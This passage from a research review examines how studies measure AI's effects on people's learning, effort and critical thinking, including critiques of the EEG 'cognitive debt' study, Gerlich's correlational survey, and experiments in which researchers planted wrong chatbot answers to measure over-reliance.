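| They lose skills they had (deskilling) | Ability before and after a period of AI use | People with the same skill who kept working without AI |

### What researchers assign and what people do

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a notation that helps to keep these things apart:

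- Z is the assigned condition, such as a chatbot that gives full answers or one that gives only hints.
- A is the realised division of mental work, meaning which parts of the planning, writing and checking the person actually does.
- Y is the immediate output, such as the finished essay.
- K0 and K1 are the person's unaided capability before and after a period of use, and ΔK is the change, K1 − K0.

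Suppose a student gets 95% on her homework with a chatbot (Y), and her unaided score rises from 40% to 45% over the term, so her ΔK is 5 points. If similar students without AI went from 40% to 55%, their ΔK is 15, so the chatbot reduced her learning by 10 points even though her homework was excellent and her ability rose. This is weaker skill formation rather than deskilling, in which ΔK is negative and lower than it would have been without AI.

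Researchers can randomise Z, but users choose A. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers the same AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar code library, then identified six ways of using the assistant from screen recordings. On a later quiz without AI, average scores ranged from 24% among people who repeatedly had the assistant debug their code to 86% among those who had it write code and then worked to understand the result.

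Random assignment made the AI group and the control group alike on average, but it didn't do the same for the six kinds of user. Programmers who ask good questions may have been more curious or more capable from the start, so the experiment doesn't establish that working to understand the code protects people. Fan's review found three experiments that randomly assigned the kind of help people got, and none that randomly assigned the division of mental work.

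Perhaps no experiment will ever set people's effort directly, since nobody can force a person to think. Researchers can still encourage more or less of it. Fan suggests keeping the chatbot the same and randomly prompting people to use it in different ways. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of hints. Their participants earned points for solving logic puzzles and could buy hints at a randomly assigned price of 0.10 or 0.18 points each. They bought an average of 6.7 hints at the low price and 3.3 at the high price, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. Because only the price was random, the people who bought the most hints within each group may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

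Some participants who are allowed to use AI don't use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) allowed half of their undergraduates to use AI while studying, and about 70% of that half did. Permission raised scores on an immediate test by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Assuming the whole gain came from students who used AI because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate that those students gained 10.4 points. The average effect of permission is useful to a college deciding whether to allow AI, but a student deciding whether to use it would learn more from the 10.4-point estimate.

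Fan's notation has no symbol for effort. K is what a person can do, but a test score also depends on how hard she tried that day. Anyone who treats the score as K1 will mistake reduced effort for a loss of ability.

### Measuring effort while the AI is there

Planting errors in an AI system's answers tests whether people check them, and Shaw and Nave used this method to measure cognitive surrender. But someone may accept an error because she doesn't know enough to spot it, like the student who had never heard of Augustus.

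Researchers therefore need to know how a participant would have done alone, either from a pretest on similar questions or a control group that answers the same questions without AI. If 80% of the control group gets a question right but only 50% of the group with the faulty chatbot does, then about 30% of the chatbot group accepted a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

Timing provides another clue. Wu and colleagues recorded the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working alone before first asking for help. Someone who works for 60 seconds of a 90-second puzzle before buying a hint gets a score of two-thirds. This score may overstate her effort, because she could have spent that minute reading her messages. Wu and colleagues excluded 14 people who kept leaving the screen.

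By tying money to accuracy, researchers can test whether people who rely on AI could do otherwise. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often and were more likely to overrule it. The money couldn't have improved their ability, so some of their usual deference must have been a choice.

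If people think less when they use AI, the AI itself may not be the cause. Long before chatbots, students could skip the work by looking up answers in the back of the textbook. A useful control group would therefore see the same answers at the same moment on an ordinary answer sheet. If both groups later did equally badly, the harm would come from having the answers, and a chatbot would matter mainly because it supplies answers to nearly everything. If the AI group did worse, something about AI, such as its apparent authority, would have to explain the difference.

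### Measuring effort after the AI has gone

To see whether people try less afterwards, researchers usually take the AI away without warning, because a warning would change how people behaved beforehand. In the picture-copying experiments, people forced to offload remembered far more if they knew a memory test was coming. To keep the test a surprise in their first experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues replaced 14 participants who had guessed there would be one. Announced tests are also useful because they measure what people can learn when they try. A study that used only surprise tests, which measure what people pick up without trying to learn, could make AI look worse for motivated students than it is.

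Losing a helper halfway through a task could also annoy or confuse people enough to lower their scores for a while. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the control group a panel of worked solutions they had already seen, then taking the panel away too.

The simplest way to measure persistence is to let people skip questions. When pay is fixed and wrong answers carry no penalty, people who skip a question have chosen not to try it. But skipping also partly reflects ability, because someone who has no idea how to divide fractions gains little by trying. Comparing people with equal pretest scores only partly solves this, because the AI group may have learned less since the pretest.

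Instead of skipping a question, some people click on an answer too quickly to have considered it, which psychologists call rapid guessing. Computers easily record these guesses, but counting them misses people who disengage slowly or leave questions blank, as *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* notes. Like skipping, rapid guessing may also happen because people can't do the question, since research cited in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* found more of it among less able people.

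### Paying people to try

A better approach is to change people's effort and see what happens to their scores. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, did this at two high schools in the US and four in Shanghai. Students had 25 minutes to answer 25 maths questions from PISA, an international test on which Shanghai had come first in 2012 and the US 36th. Just before the test, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of the American students 25 one-dollar bills and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. A group in Shanghai got a similar offer in yuan. The students hadn't known about the money in advance, so it could affect only how hard they tried on the test, not how much they had studied.

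In a 2017 working paper, Gneezy and colleagues reported that the money raised American students' scores by about one and a half questions and left Shanghai scores almost unchanged. The Americans attempted more questions, especially in the second half of the test, where many unpaid students had given up. They also got a higher proportion of those questions right, so they were thinking harder as well as guessing more. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same improvement on the real PISA would have moved the US from 36th to about 19th.

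The effect of payment was largest for students near the American average, which suggests that they had been holding back effort. Paid students who were far below the average also attempted more questions but got hardly any more right, possibly because they didn't understand the material.

Payment may make no difference because people can't do better or because they are already trying hard. The first reason probably applies to the weakest Americans and the second to the Shanghai students. Their very different scores make these cases easy to tell apart, but someone with a middling score could be in either position. The payment could also be too small to matter to people.

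Researchers could pay a random half of the AI group and a random half of the control group, then compare the gap between the groups with and without pay. If the AI group is 6 points behind among unpaid participants and 2 points behind among paid ones, withheld effort explains about 4 points of the gap. Paying only the AI group would be misleading, because the control group might have been holding back too.

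### Never learned, or forgotten?

People who still do badly when money is at stake probably lack the skill. Any claim about deskilling also needs a pretest, or at least some other record of what people could do before, to show whether they ever had it.

A pretest needs a control group, because people also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Wu and colleagues tested people before, during and after a period when hints were available. The group with no AI almost doubled its speed, from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects per minute, while the group with cheap hints improved by 1.3. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it illustrates how people can do better than on their own pretest and still learn less than they would have without AI. Wu and colleagues would have missed the difference if they had counted only correct answers, because the groups were equally accurate at the end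 and differed only in how long they took.

The same problem arises when people get worse. In one study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found fewer growths after their hospitals had introduced it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could explain the decline.

The timing of the test also matters. People who have just lost an AI helper may be tired, irritated or still expecting an answer to appear. These effects should mostly wear off within a week, but gaps in what they learned will remain. A delayed test also measures how much both groups forget, though people may study in the meantime or go back to using AI. Contractor and Reyes brought students back after about a week without telling them there would be another test, and only 5% had looked up anything more about the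 topic.

The test should also include questions that people haven't seen before. A student who watches a chatbot take 15% off an $80 coat may remember the answer, $68, without understanding percentages. She would need to understand them to work out the original price of a coat that costs $68 after a 15% discount. Psychologists call applying knowledge to a new problem transfer, and Fan counts both transfer and retention as part of K.

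Finally, researchers can teach people the skill and measure how quickly they learn it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, even when he could no longer recite it. Similarly, an accountant who has forgotten how to do long division should need less practice than someone who never knew. The relearning test has to come last because it restores the skill that the other tests measure. Researchers also need to compare the results with those of beginners of similar general ability, since some people learn everything quickly.

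### An invented example

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 students to three versions of a month-long course on percentages. One group has a chatbot that only checks answers the students have worked out, another has a chatbot that gives them the answers, and the third has no AI. At the end of the course, the researchers remove the chatbots without warning and give everyone a test. Just before the test, they tell a random half of each group that they will earn a dollar for each correct answer. Two weeks later, all the students take another test, this time without pay, and then practise until they get five problems in a row right.

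| | Chatbot checks answers | Chatbot gives answers | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest (out of 20) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test after the course, unpaid | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Test after the course, paid | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Test two weeks later, unpaid | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Practice problems needed | 6 | 30 | 6 |

Without pay, students in both chatbot groups score 8, six points below the students with no AI. A researcher who ran only this unpaid test would conclude that the two chatbots were equally harmful.

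When paid, the students whose chatbot only checked their work score 13, and their gap with the no-AI group shrinks from six points to one. They had learned most of the material but weren't trying without pay. The remaining one-point gap may be chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of about 1. Two weeks later, these students do as well as the no-AI group without pay, so their reluctance has passed. If they still scored 8 without pay and 12 with it, they would be persistently unwilling to use a skill they had. That would also be worrying, but more arithmetic lessons wouldn't fix it.

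The students whose chatbot gave them answers score 8 whether or not they are paid to do well, and two weeks' rest doesn't raise their score. They need 30 practice problems to learn the skill. If students who never took the course need about 35, the chatbot group never learned most of the skill in the first place. If the same group had instead averaged 14 on the pretest, their 8 would mean that they had lost a skill, and they would probably have needed far fewer than 30 problems to regain it.

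### What can go wrong

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the same sorts of people stay in each. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but the AI group could solve them by asking the AI. The final analysis left out 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the remaining controls may well have been better at maths to begin with. Screening people with an unaided pretest is fairer. Studies with a delayed test also risk losing discouraged students before they take it. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% returned.

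Unequal practice is harder to deal with, because missed practice is part of how AI harms learning. If a control group works through a dozen problems and then outperforms the AI group, the AI group may have lost no ability and only missed the practice. Its members may also have spent less time on the task. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so their experiment measures how much people learn from a fixed amount of study with AI. Outside the laboratory, students can stop as soon as they finish their homework, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to a fall in the time students spend on maths problems. An experiment with equal study time could therefore make AI look better for learning than it is in practice.

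Online participants usually earn a fixed fee, so they have little reason to care about their score. The comparison may still be fair if AI users and controls care equally little, but AI users who have got used to instant answers could be especially inclined to make less effort. That would matter, since a lot of everyday thinking also has low stakes, but it wouldn't be evidence that they have become less able. Contractor and Reyes raised the stakes by giving students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with 30 prizes of $100.

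Participants in the control group may also use AI secretly. If they use it while practising, the two groups become more alike and any effect of AI looks smaller. If participants in either group use it on the final test, they hide whatever they failed to learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found this pattern on a large scale. After ChatGPT's release, students retained less on supervised tests of problems that AI can easily solve, but appeared to retain more on unsupervised ones.

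Secret AI use varies greatly with where researchers recruit their participants. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that 8% of participants on Prolific were flagged for using AI on a short survey, compared with 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is very large. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured use more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their work on Prolific. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted ones. This is reassuring for Prolific studies in general, though participants are more tempted to use AI on a hard maths test than on most surveys.

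Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI use was more common in studies that paid more. Paying for correct answers could therefore raise scores both by encouraging honest people to try harder and by encouraging others to cheat. Holding the test in a supervised room is the obvious solution, though an imperfect one. In Contractor and Reyes's laboratory, students who had been allowed to study with AI were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed, by 6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 10 according to the students themselves. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the AI group's apparent gain on that test. When the students returned a week later, nobody was caught breaking the rules or admitted to it.

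## Do people think less while they are using AI?

People usually put less effort into a task when AI helps them, but the most famous evidence for this is some of the weakest. Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they have recorded people's brain activity, asked them how hard they were thinking, and looked at whether heavy AI users do worse on measures of critical thinking.

### Essays, electrodes and "cognitive debt"

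In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 college students in the Boston area to write short essays on topics from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Eighteen could use ChatGPT, 18 could use Google, and 18, the "brain-only" group, had no tools. Each student wrote one essay in each of three sessions, under the same conditions each time. Eighteen students came back for a fourth session, in which nine from the ChatGPT group wrote without it and nine from the brain-only group used it. The four sessions took place over four months.

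The students wore scalp electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity while they wrote, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues estimated connectivity from how well the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another a moment later. They reported that connectivity was strongest in the brain-only group, weaker with Google and weakest with ChatGPT.

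After the first session, the researchers asked the students to quote from the essay they had just written. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users (83%) couldn't do so accurately, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. Both results are to be expected if ChatGPT wrote most of the sentences, because people remember a sentence better when they compose it themselves. The results suggest that these students did less of the writing, but not that their memory had got worse.

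In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had to write alone, and their connectivity was still weaker than the brain-only group's had been by the third essay. Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as a sign of "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now weakens people's thinking later. The phrase adapts a programmers' metaphor. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham first used "debt" in 1992 for the problems that build up when programmers release immature code to save time. Some software researchers now use "cognitive debt" for a different problem, in which a team gradually stops understanding its own system.

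The term "debt" implies that people are worse off later, as well as less engaged while they have help. Only the fourth session could show such a later effect, and it is the weakest part of the study. The former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, whereas the brain-only students had practised three times. Kosmyna and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users' connectivity lay between the brain-only group's first and third sessions. That is roughly what one would expect of people who had written about the topic once before, but never unaided in the laboratory.

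Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a better comparison would have included students who wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without such a group, nobody can separate the effect of losing ChatGPT from the effect of seeing the topic again.

### Did ChatGPT cut brain activity by 55%?

Many headlines and social media posts reduced the EEG results to a single percentage, usually 55% or 47%. One thread about whether ChatGPT had made people "cognitively bankrupt" used the 47% figure and got about 17 million impressions in a day, according to the blog post *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*.

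The 47% appears to come from the alpha band, brain rhythms at around ten cycles per second. The paper reports 79 "significant connections" in this band for the brain-only group and 42 for the ChatGPT group, which is 47% fewer. But Stanković and colleagues explain that a connection counted as significant if the coupling between two electrodes was significantly stronger in one group than in another. So 79 connections were stronger in students without tools, and 42 other connections were stronger in students with ChatGPT. This favours the brain-only group, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT users lost 47% of their connections. In the faster beta band, the same method seems to favour the ChatGPT group.

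The 55% claim usually started out as "up to 55%", which describes the largest difference between the groups, not the typical one. The figure refers to how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the brain became inactive. Writing with ChatGPT is also a different activity from writing alone. A student who reads a suggested paragraph, changes a few words and types another request is mostly reading, so her brain activity would probably look different even if she concentrated just as hard.

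Kosmyna and colleagues didn't claim that ChatGPT makes people stupid. In a published FAQ, they asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb" and "brain rot", Make Tech Easier reports.

### How much can the EEG study bear?

Stanković and colleagues praise the study's ambition and dataset but think the data support much weaker conclusions than the paper's. Their main concern is the small sample. They calculate that a design like this would need about 159 participants, three times as many as it had, for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer participants, but the fourth session had only nine people per group. Some comparisons between essay topics used as few as two to four essays. In samples that small, differences that reach statistical significance tend to be exaggerated.

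The number of tests makes this worse. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 separate analyses on pairs of electrodes. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 analyses would produce about 50 significant results even if ChatGPT made no difference. The paper mentions a statistical correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how consistently the researchers had applied it.

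The write-up also contains contradictions. In one place, the paper reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than the students who had just switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion it reports the opposite. This matters a lot for "cognitive debt", because the fourth session was supposed to show whether ChatGPT users still remembered less after they lost access to ChatGPT.

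The Google group's results are also a problem for the theory. Students who used a search engine did not differ significantly from students with no tools in how well they could quote their essays. If handing over more of the work builds up more debt, the search engine users should have remembered less. Perhaps searching does no harm because the student still has to write the sentences. In that case, the problem would be letting AI write rather than using outside help in general.

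Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reasonably calls it "suggestive at most". The safest conclusion is that students who had ChatGPT for a 20-minute essay did less of the composing. The students complained that they were short of time, which probably made them rely on ChatGPT more than they would have at home.

*The cognitive impacts of large language model interactions* (Jiang, Wu and Leung, 2025) uses EEG data but does not measure how hard people think while using AI, because nobody in the recordings was using a language model. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to recognise emotions in four public collections of EEG recordings, all older than ChatGPT. In one set of results, 32 people had watched 40 one-minute videos chosen to provoke emotions, and the program classified the recordings with 84% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues argue that the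 recordings are relevant because emotional and demanding material engages some of the same brain processes as problem-solving.

### What people say about their own effort

Surveys cover real work and far more people than EEG studies do. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. For each one, the workers said whether they had thought critically and how much effort various kinds of thinking had taken compared with doing the task without AI.

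People usually reported less effort when using AI, ranging from 55% of cases for evaluating ideas or output to 79% for understanding material. They were less likely to report thinking critically if they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to if they were more confident in their own ability.

This fits Klein and Klein's sovereignty trap, but it also fits sensible behaviour. A manager who asks AI for a polite reminder about a meeting can be confident in the result and has little reason to think critically about it. If she asks for a summary of a new tax law, she should trust the AI less and check more. She would then think less critically when she was more confident in the AI, but only because she was judging each task well. To find out whether people trust AI too much, researchers have to know when it was wrong, and Lee and colleagues had only the workers'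 accounts.

The workers also said they spent less effort finding information and more verifying what the AI had found. Instead of solving a problem themselves, they worked on fitting the AI's answer to their situation. They also had to steer the AI and take responsibility for the result, which Lee and colleagues call "task stewardship". An analyst preparing a report on a competitor might once have spent the morning reading company accounts and the afternoon writing. With AI, she gets a draft in minutes and spends an hour checking its figures. She does less work, but the checking may require harder thinking than much of the reading it replaced.

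*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) of 299 students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Similarly, students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate work become less able to do it alone and so delegate more. Klein and Klein describe nearly the same cycle. But the survey's link between trust and engagement can't show that delegating work led students to delegate more over time. Students who care little about understanding a subject may be more likely to use AI routinely from the start.

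Researchers can avoid that problem by running experiments in which they decide who gets the AI. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) compared students who wrote with ChatGPT to students who wrote without it, and the ChatGPT users reported lower engagement. The sample was small, and the only measure was a questionnaire, so the result still depends entirely on the students' own impressions.

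People can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey had to judge their effort, which is harder to judge than speed. They had to remember how much they had thought during a task and compare it with how much they would have thought without AI, though they had never done the task that way.

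Still, most of the workers are probably right about the direction of the change. Much of what people ask AI to do is work they would otherwise have done themselves, and they know when they didn't write a paragraph. Studies of behaviour also suggest that people put in less effort when they have AI. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI system evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a system he had deliberately made less accurate. Study time on a mathematics learning platform also fell after ChatGPT's release, mostly on problems that AI can solve.

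Dell'Acqua's experiment is particularly useful because both groups had AI, so having a tool can't by itself explain why one group was less careful. The recruiters' behaviour fits Klein and Klein's prediction about better AI. However, this is only one experiment, and it used a system that scored job applicants, not a chatbot.

### Gerlich's correlation with critical thinking

The largest numbers in this debate come from Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a study of 666 people in the UK. He asked them how much they used AI tools and how much they offloaded their thinking. He assessed their critical thinking using both an established test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, and questions about their own habits. He also interviewed some of them.

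In Gerlich's study, people who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68, according to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026). Squaring the correlation gives 0.46, so AI use could statistically account for 46% of the differences between people's scores. In the Montreal study of drivers, GPS experience accounted for about 4%. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, reports that the link between AI use and critical thinking was strongest among younger users. The journal *Societies* published Gerlich's paper and issued a correction to it later in 2025.

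Gerlich's correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking is very large for this kind of research, which is a reason to doubt it. ChatGPT was only about two years old when the paper appeared. People develop their critical thinking over decades of school and work, so AI would have had to undo a great deal of it very quickly. Part of the correlation may come from relying on people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who likes to present herself as an independent thinker could easily understate how much she uses AI and overstate how often she questions sources.

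Gerlich also used a mediation analysis to test whether the data fit a chain of causes in which using AI leads people to offload more, and offloading weakens their critical thinking. The estimated effect along this path was −0.25. Gerlich concluded that offloading explains part of the link between AI use and critical thinking.

Mediation analysis can't establish what causes what when the data come from a single survey. The researcher chooses the order of the chain, and the calculation estimates how strong each step would be if that order were right. As with GPS, the order could be the reverse. Someone who finds it hard to weigh up evidence has more reason to ask a chatbot to do it, so she may offload a lot and use AI a lot because her critical thinking was already weak.

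Alternatively, a third factor could produce all three. Suppose people differ in how much they dislike mental effort, and this dislike has a correlation of 0.81 with AI use, 0.89 with offloading and −0.84 with critical thinking. Suppose also that AI has no effect on anyone's thinking. Multiplying the correlations gives the links that a survey would then find:

| Link | Gerlich's result | What the dislike of effort alone would produce |
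|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.72 | 0.81 × 0.89 = 0.72 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.75 | 0.89 × −0.84 = −0.75 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.68 | 0.81 × −0.84 = −0.68 |

The match is exact. A single trait is unlikely to correlate so strongly with all three, but several causes, including need for cognition, education and how people answer questionnaires, could together produce the same pattern.

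Age could contribute too. Imagine 100 students, 80 of whom are heavy AI users, and 100 older graduates, 20 of whom are. The students average 60 points on a critical-thinking test and the graduates average 80, whether or not they use AI. Altogether, the heavy users average 64 and the light users 76. AI would seem to lower scores by 12 points even though it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing people of the same age and education, but they can account only for differences they have measured.

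Gerlich may still be right about the cause. A survey would find a negative correlation if AI weakened critical thinking, but it would also find one in the other cases, so the result should only slightly raise anyone's confidence that AI is to blame. The result is also weak evidence of how much effort people make while using AI, because the scores partly reflect ability.

### Is thinking less harmful?

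Even if people think less while using AI, lower brain activity doesn't show whether this is bad for them. In 1992, Richard Haier and colleagues scanned people's brains before and after several weeks of practice at the computer game Tetris. The players became more efficient with practice. Their scores rose more than sevenfold, while the surface regions of their brains used less glucose, the brain's main fuel.

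Efficiency probably doesn't explain the lower brain activity in the essay experiment. The Tetris players did the same task better with less activity, whereas a student using ChatGPT has handed over part of the task, and there is no reason to think her brain has become better at that part. She is more like someone who takes a taxi instead of walking. The passenger's heart rate is lower than if she had walked, but we can't judge her fitness from that. Taking taxis becomes a problem only if walking was her main exercise.

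How much a student loses by saving mental effort depends on what the effort would have taught her. If she lets AI format her bibliography, she loses very little, because formatting wouldn't have taught her much. If she lets it construct her argument, she misses the practice that the essay was meant to provide. Measures of brain connectivity and questionnaires about overall effort can't distinguish these two cases. They could even rank them in the wrong order, since formatting a long bibliography may be more tiring than writing a careless argument.

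People can also spend the effort they save on something else. Laboratory experiments mostly prevent this, because a student who finishes her essay early in an EEG laboratory has nothing else to do, while workers usually have another task. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, chatbots saved these workers a modest amount of time but had no significant effect on their recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations studied. Most of those who saved time said they used it for other tasks.

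Those tasks could have been more demanding than the ones they handed over, or similar to them. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time might use the extra hours to think about an unusual case, or to approve twice as many contracts. We can't tell which she did from her hours. The workers in Lee and colleagues' study say that some of their effort went into checking, but people who monitor a system that rarely fails become less attentive the longer they do it. So a worker may check her first AI draft of the day much more carefully than her tenth.

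Very few studies have measured effort continuously as people work with AI, and even fewer have tracked what people do with the effort they save. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a planned randomised trial with college students that would fill part of this gap. While the students do analytical writing, the researchers plan to track the width of their pupils, which widen as a task gets harder, and to use light sensors on the scalp to measure blood flow in the outer layer of the brain. The trial is meant to find out whether AI mainly reduces students' effort or helps them put in more.

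Pupil size and blood flow can show when a student is working hard, but not what she is working on. She might be looking for the flaw in an argument or repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to sound less formal. To tell these apart, researchers would need to match the recordings to what was on her screen, as Shen and Tamkin did when they watched how programmers used their assistant.

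## How often do people accept wrong AI answers, and why?

People who think less because an AI is helping them may still get the right answer. So to find out whether people rely on AI too much, researchers have to know when its answers are wrong, and the easiest way to know is to insert errors deliberately.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, where a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. Some participants had a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. Three experiments and a small online replication produced 9,593 trials (one person attempting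 one puzzle) from 1,372 people.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

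Shaw and Nave treat this as cognitive surrender, the uncritical adoption of an AI answer. Across all the experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, but some of these people may have thought about the answer and found it convincing, just as many people are convinced that the ball costs ten cents.

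They also propose that AI has become a "System 3" alongside fast and slow thinking. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Seven puzzles can't establish that much influence. The results don't require a third system either, because ordinary dual-process theory also predicts that people will often take a plausible answer instead of working one out.

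### How much did the wrong answers matter?

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot misled the people who consulted it. People without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably mostly by giving the tempting answer. Someone who would have said ten cents anyway still counts as following the chatbot if it also said ten cents, even though it didn't change her answer.

The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate of the harm. When the chatbot was wrong, people got 31.5% of the puzzles right instead of 45.8%, a loss of 14.3 points. They consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so if all the harm came from those consultations, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People gave the chatbot's wrong answer in about 80 of every 100 consultations, but on this estimate they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those 80.

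This calculation assumes that the two groups were equally good at the puzzles, which random assignment makes likely, and that an unopened chat window does no harm. The second assumption seems reasonable because, in the second experiment, people who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as people without it. The 27 points are a net figure, so if a suspicious answer made a few people think harder and solve the puzzle, the chatbot misled slightly more people than that figure suggests.

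However, 27 in 100 understates how persuasive the chatbot was, because more than half of the people would have been wrong anyway. If those who consulted it would otherwise have scored 45.8% like everyone else, its wrong answers replaced about 27 of every 46 right ones, or 59%. That is well below 79.8%, but still high for puzzles that people can check with simple arithmetic.

The same results imply that access to the chatbot raises average accuracy once the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. If it is right with probability p, people with access will on average get 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent of the puzzles right. This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when p is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.36.

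The 36% threshold is based on the assumption that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often however accurate it was, but they would probably learn to ignore one that was usually wrong. Two other assumptions are that all mistakes are equally serious and that the chatbot is no more likely to fail on hard puzzles than on easy ones. The threshold also reflects only the answers people give at the time, not anything they would have learned by working alone.

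### Confidence, time pressure and personality

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Their average accuracy was only about five points higher, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, and people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

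The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right under the time limit when it was correct, much more than people without AI got with unlimited time. Their accuracy was only 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong.

Time pressure did not make people more likely to ask for help. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the time limit and 53.9% without it, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. They followed wrong answers at similar rates, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it.

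Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, seemed to protect people from accepting wrong answers. For those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test, the odds of following a wrong answer were about a quarter as high. People high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. But when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. Neither trait predicted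 whether people followed wrong answers in the second experiment, but both were protective when Shaw and Nave pooled all their data. This gives some support to Klein and Klein's prediction that people who dislike mental effort are most at risk.

### Why pay and feedback are hard to separate

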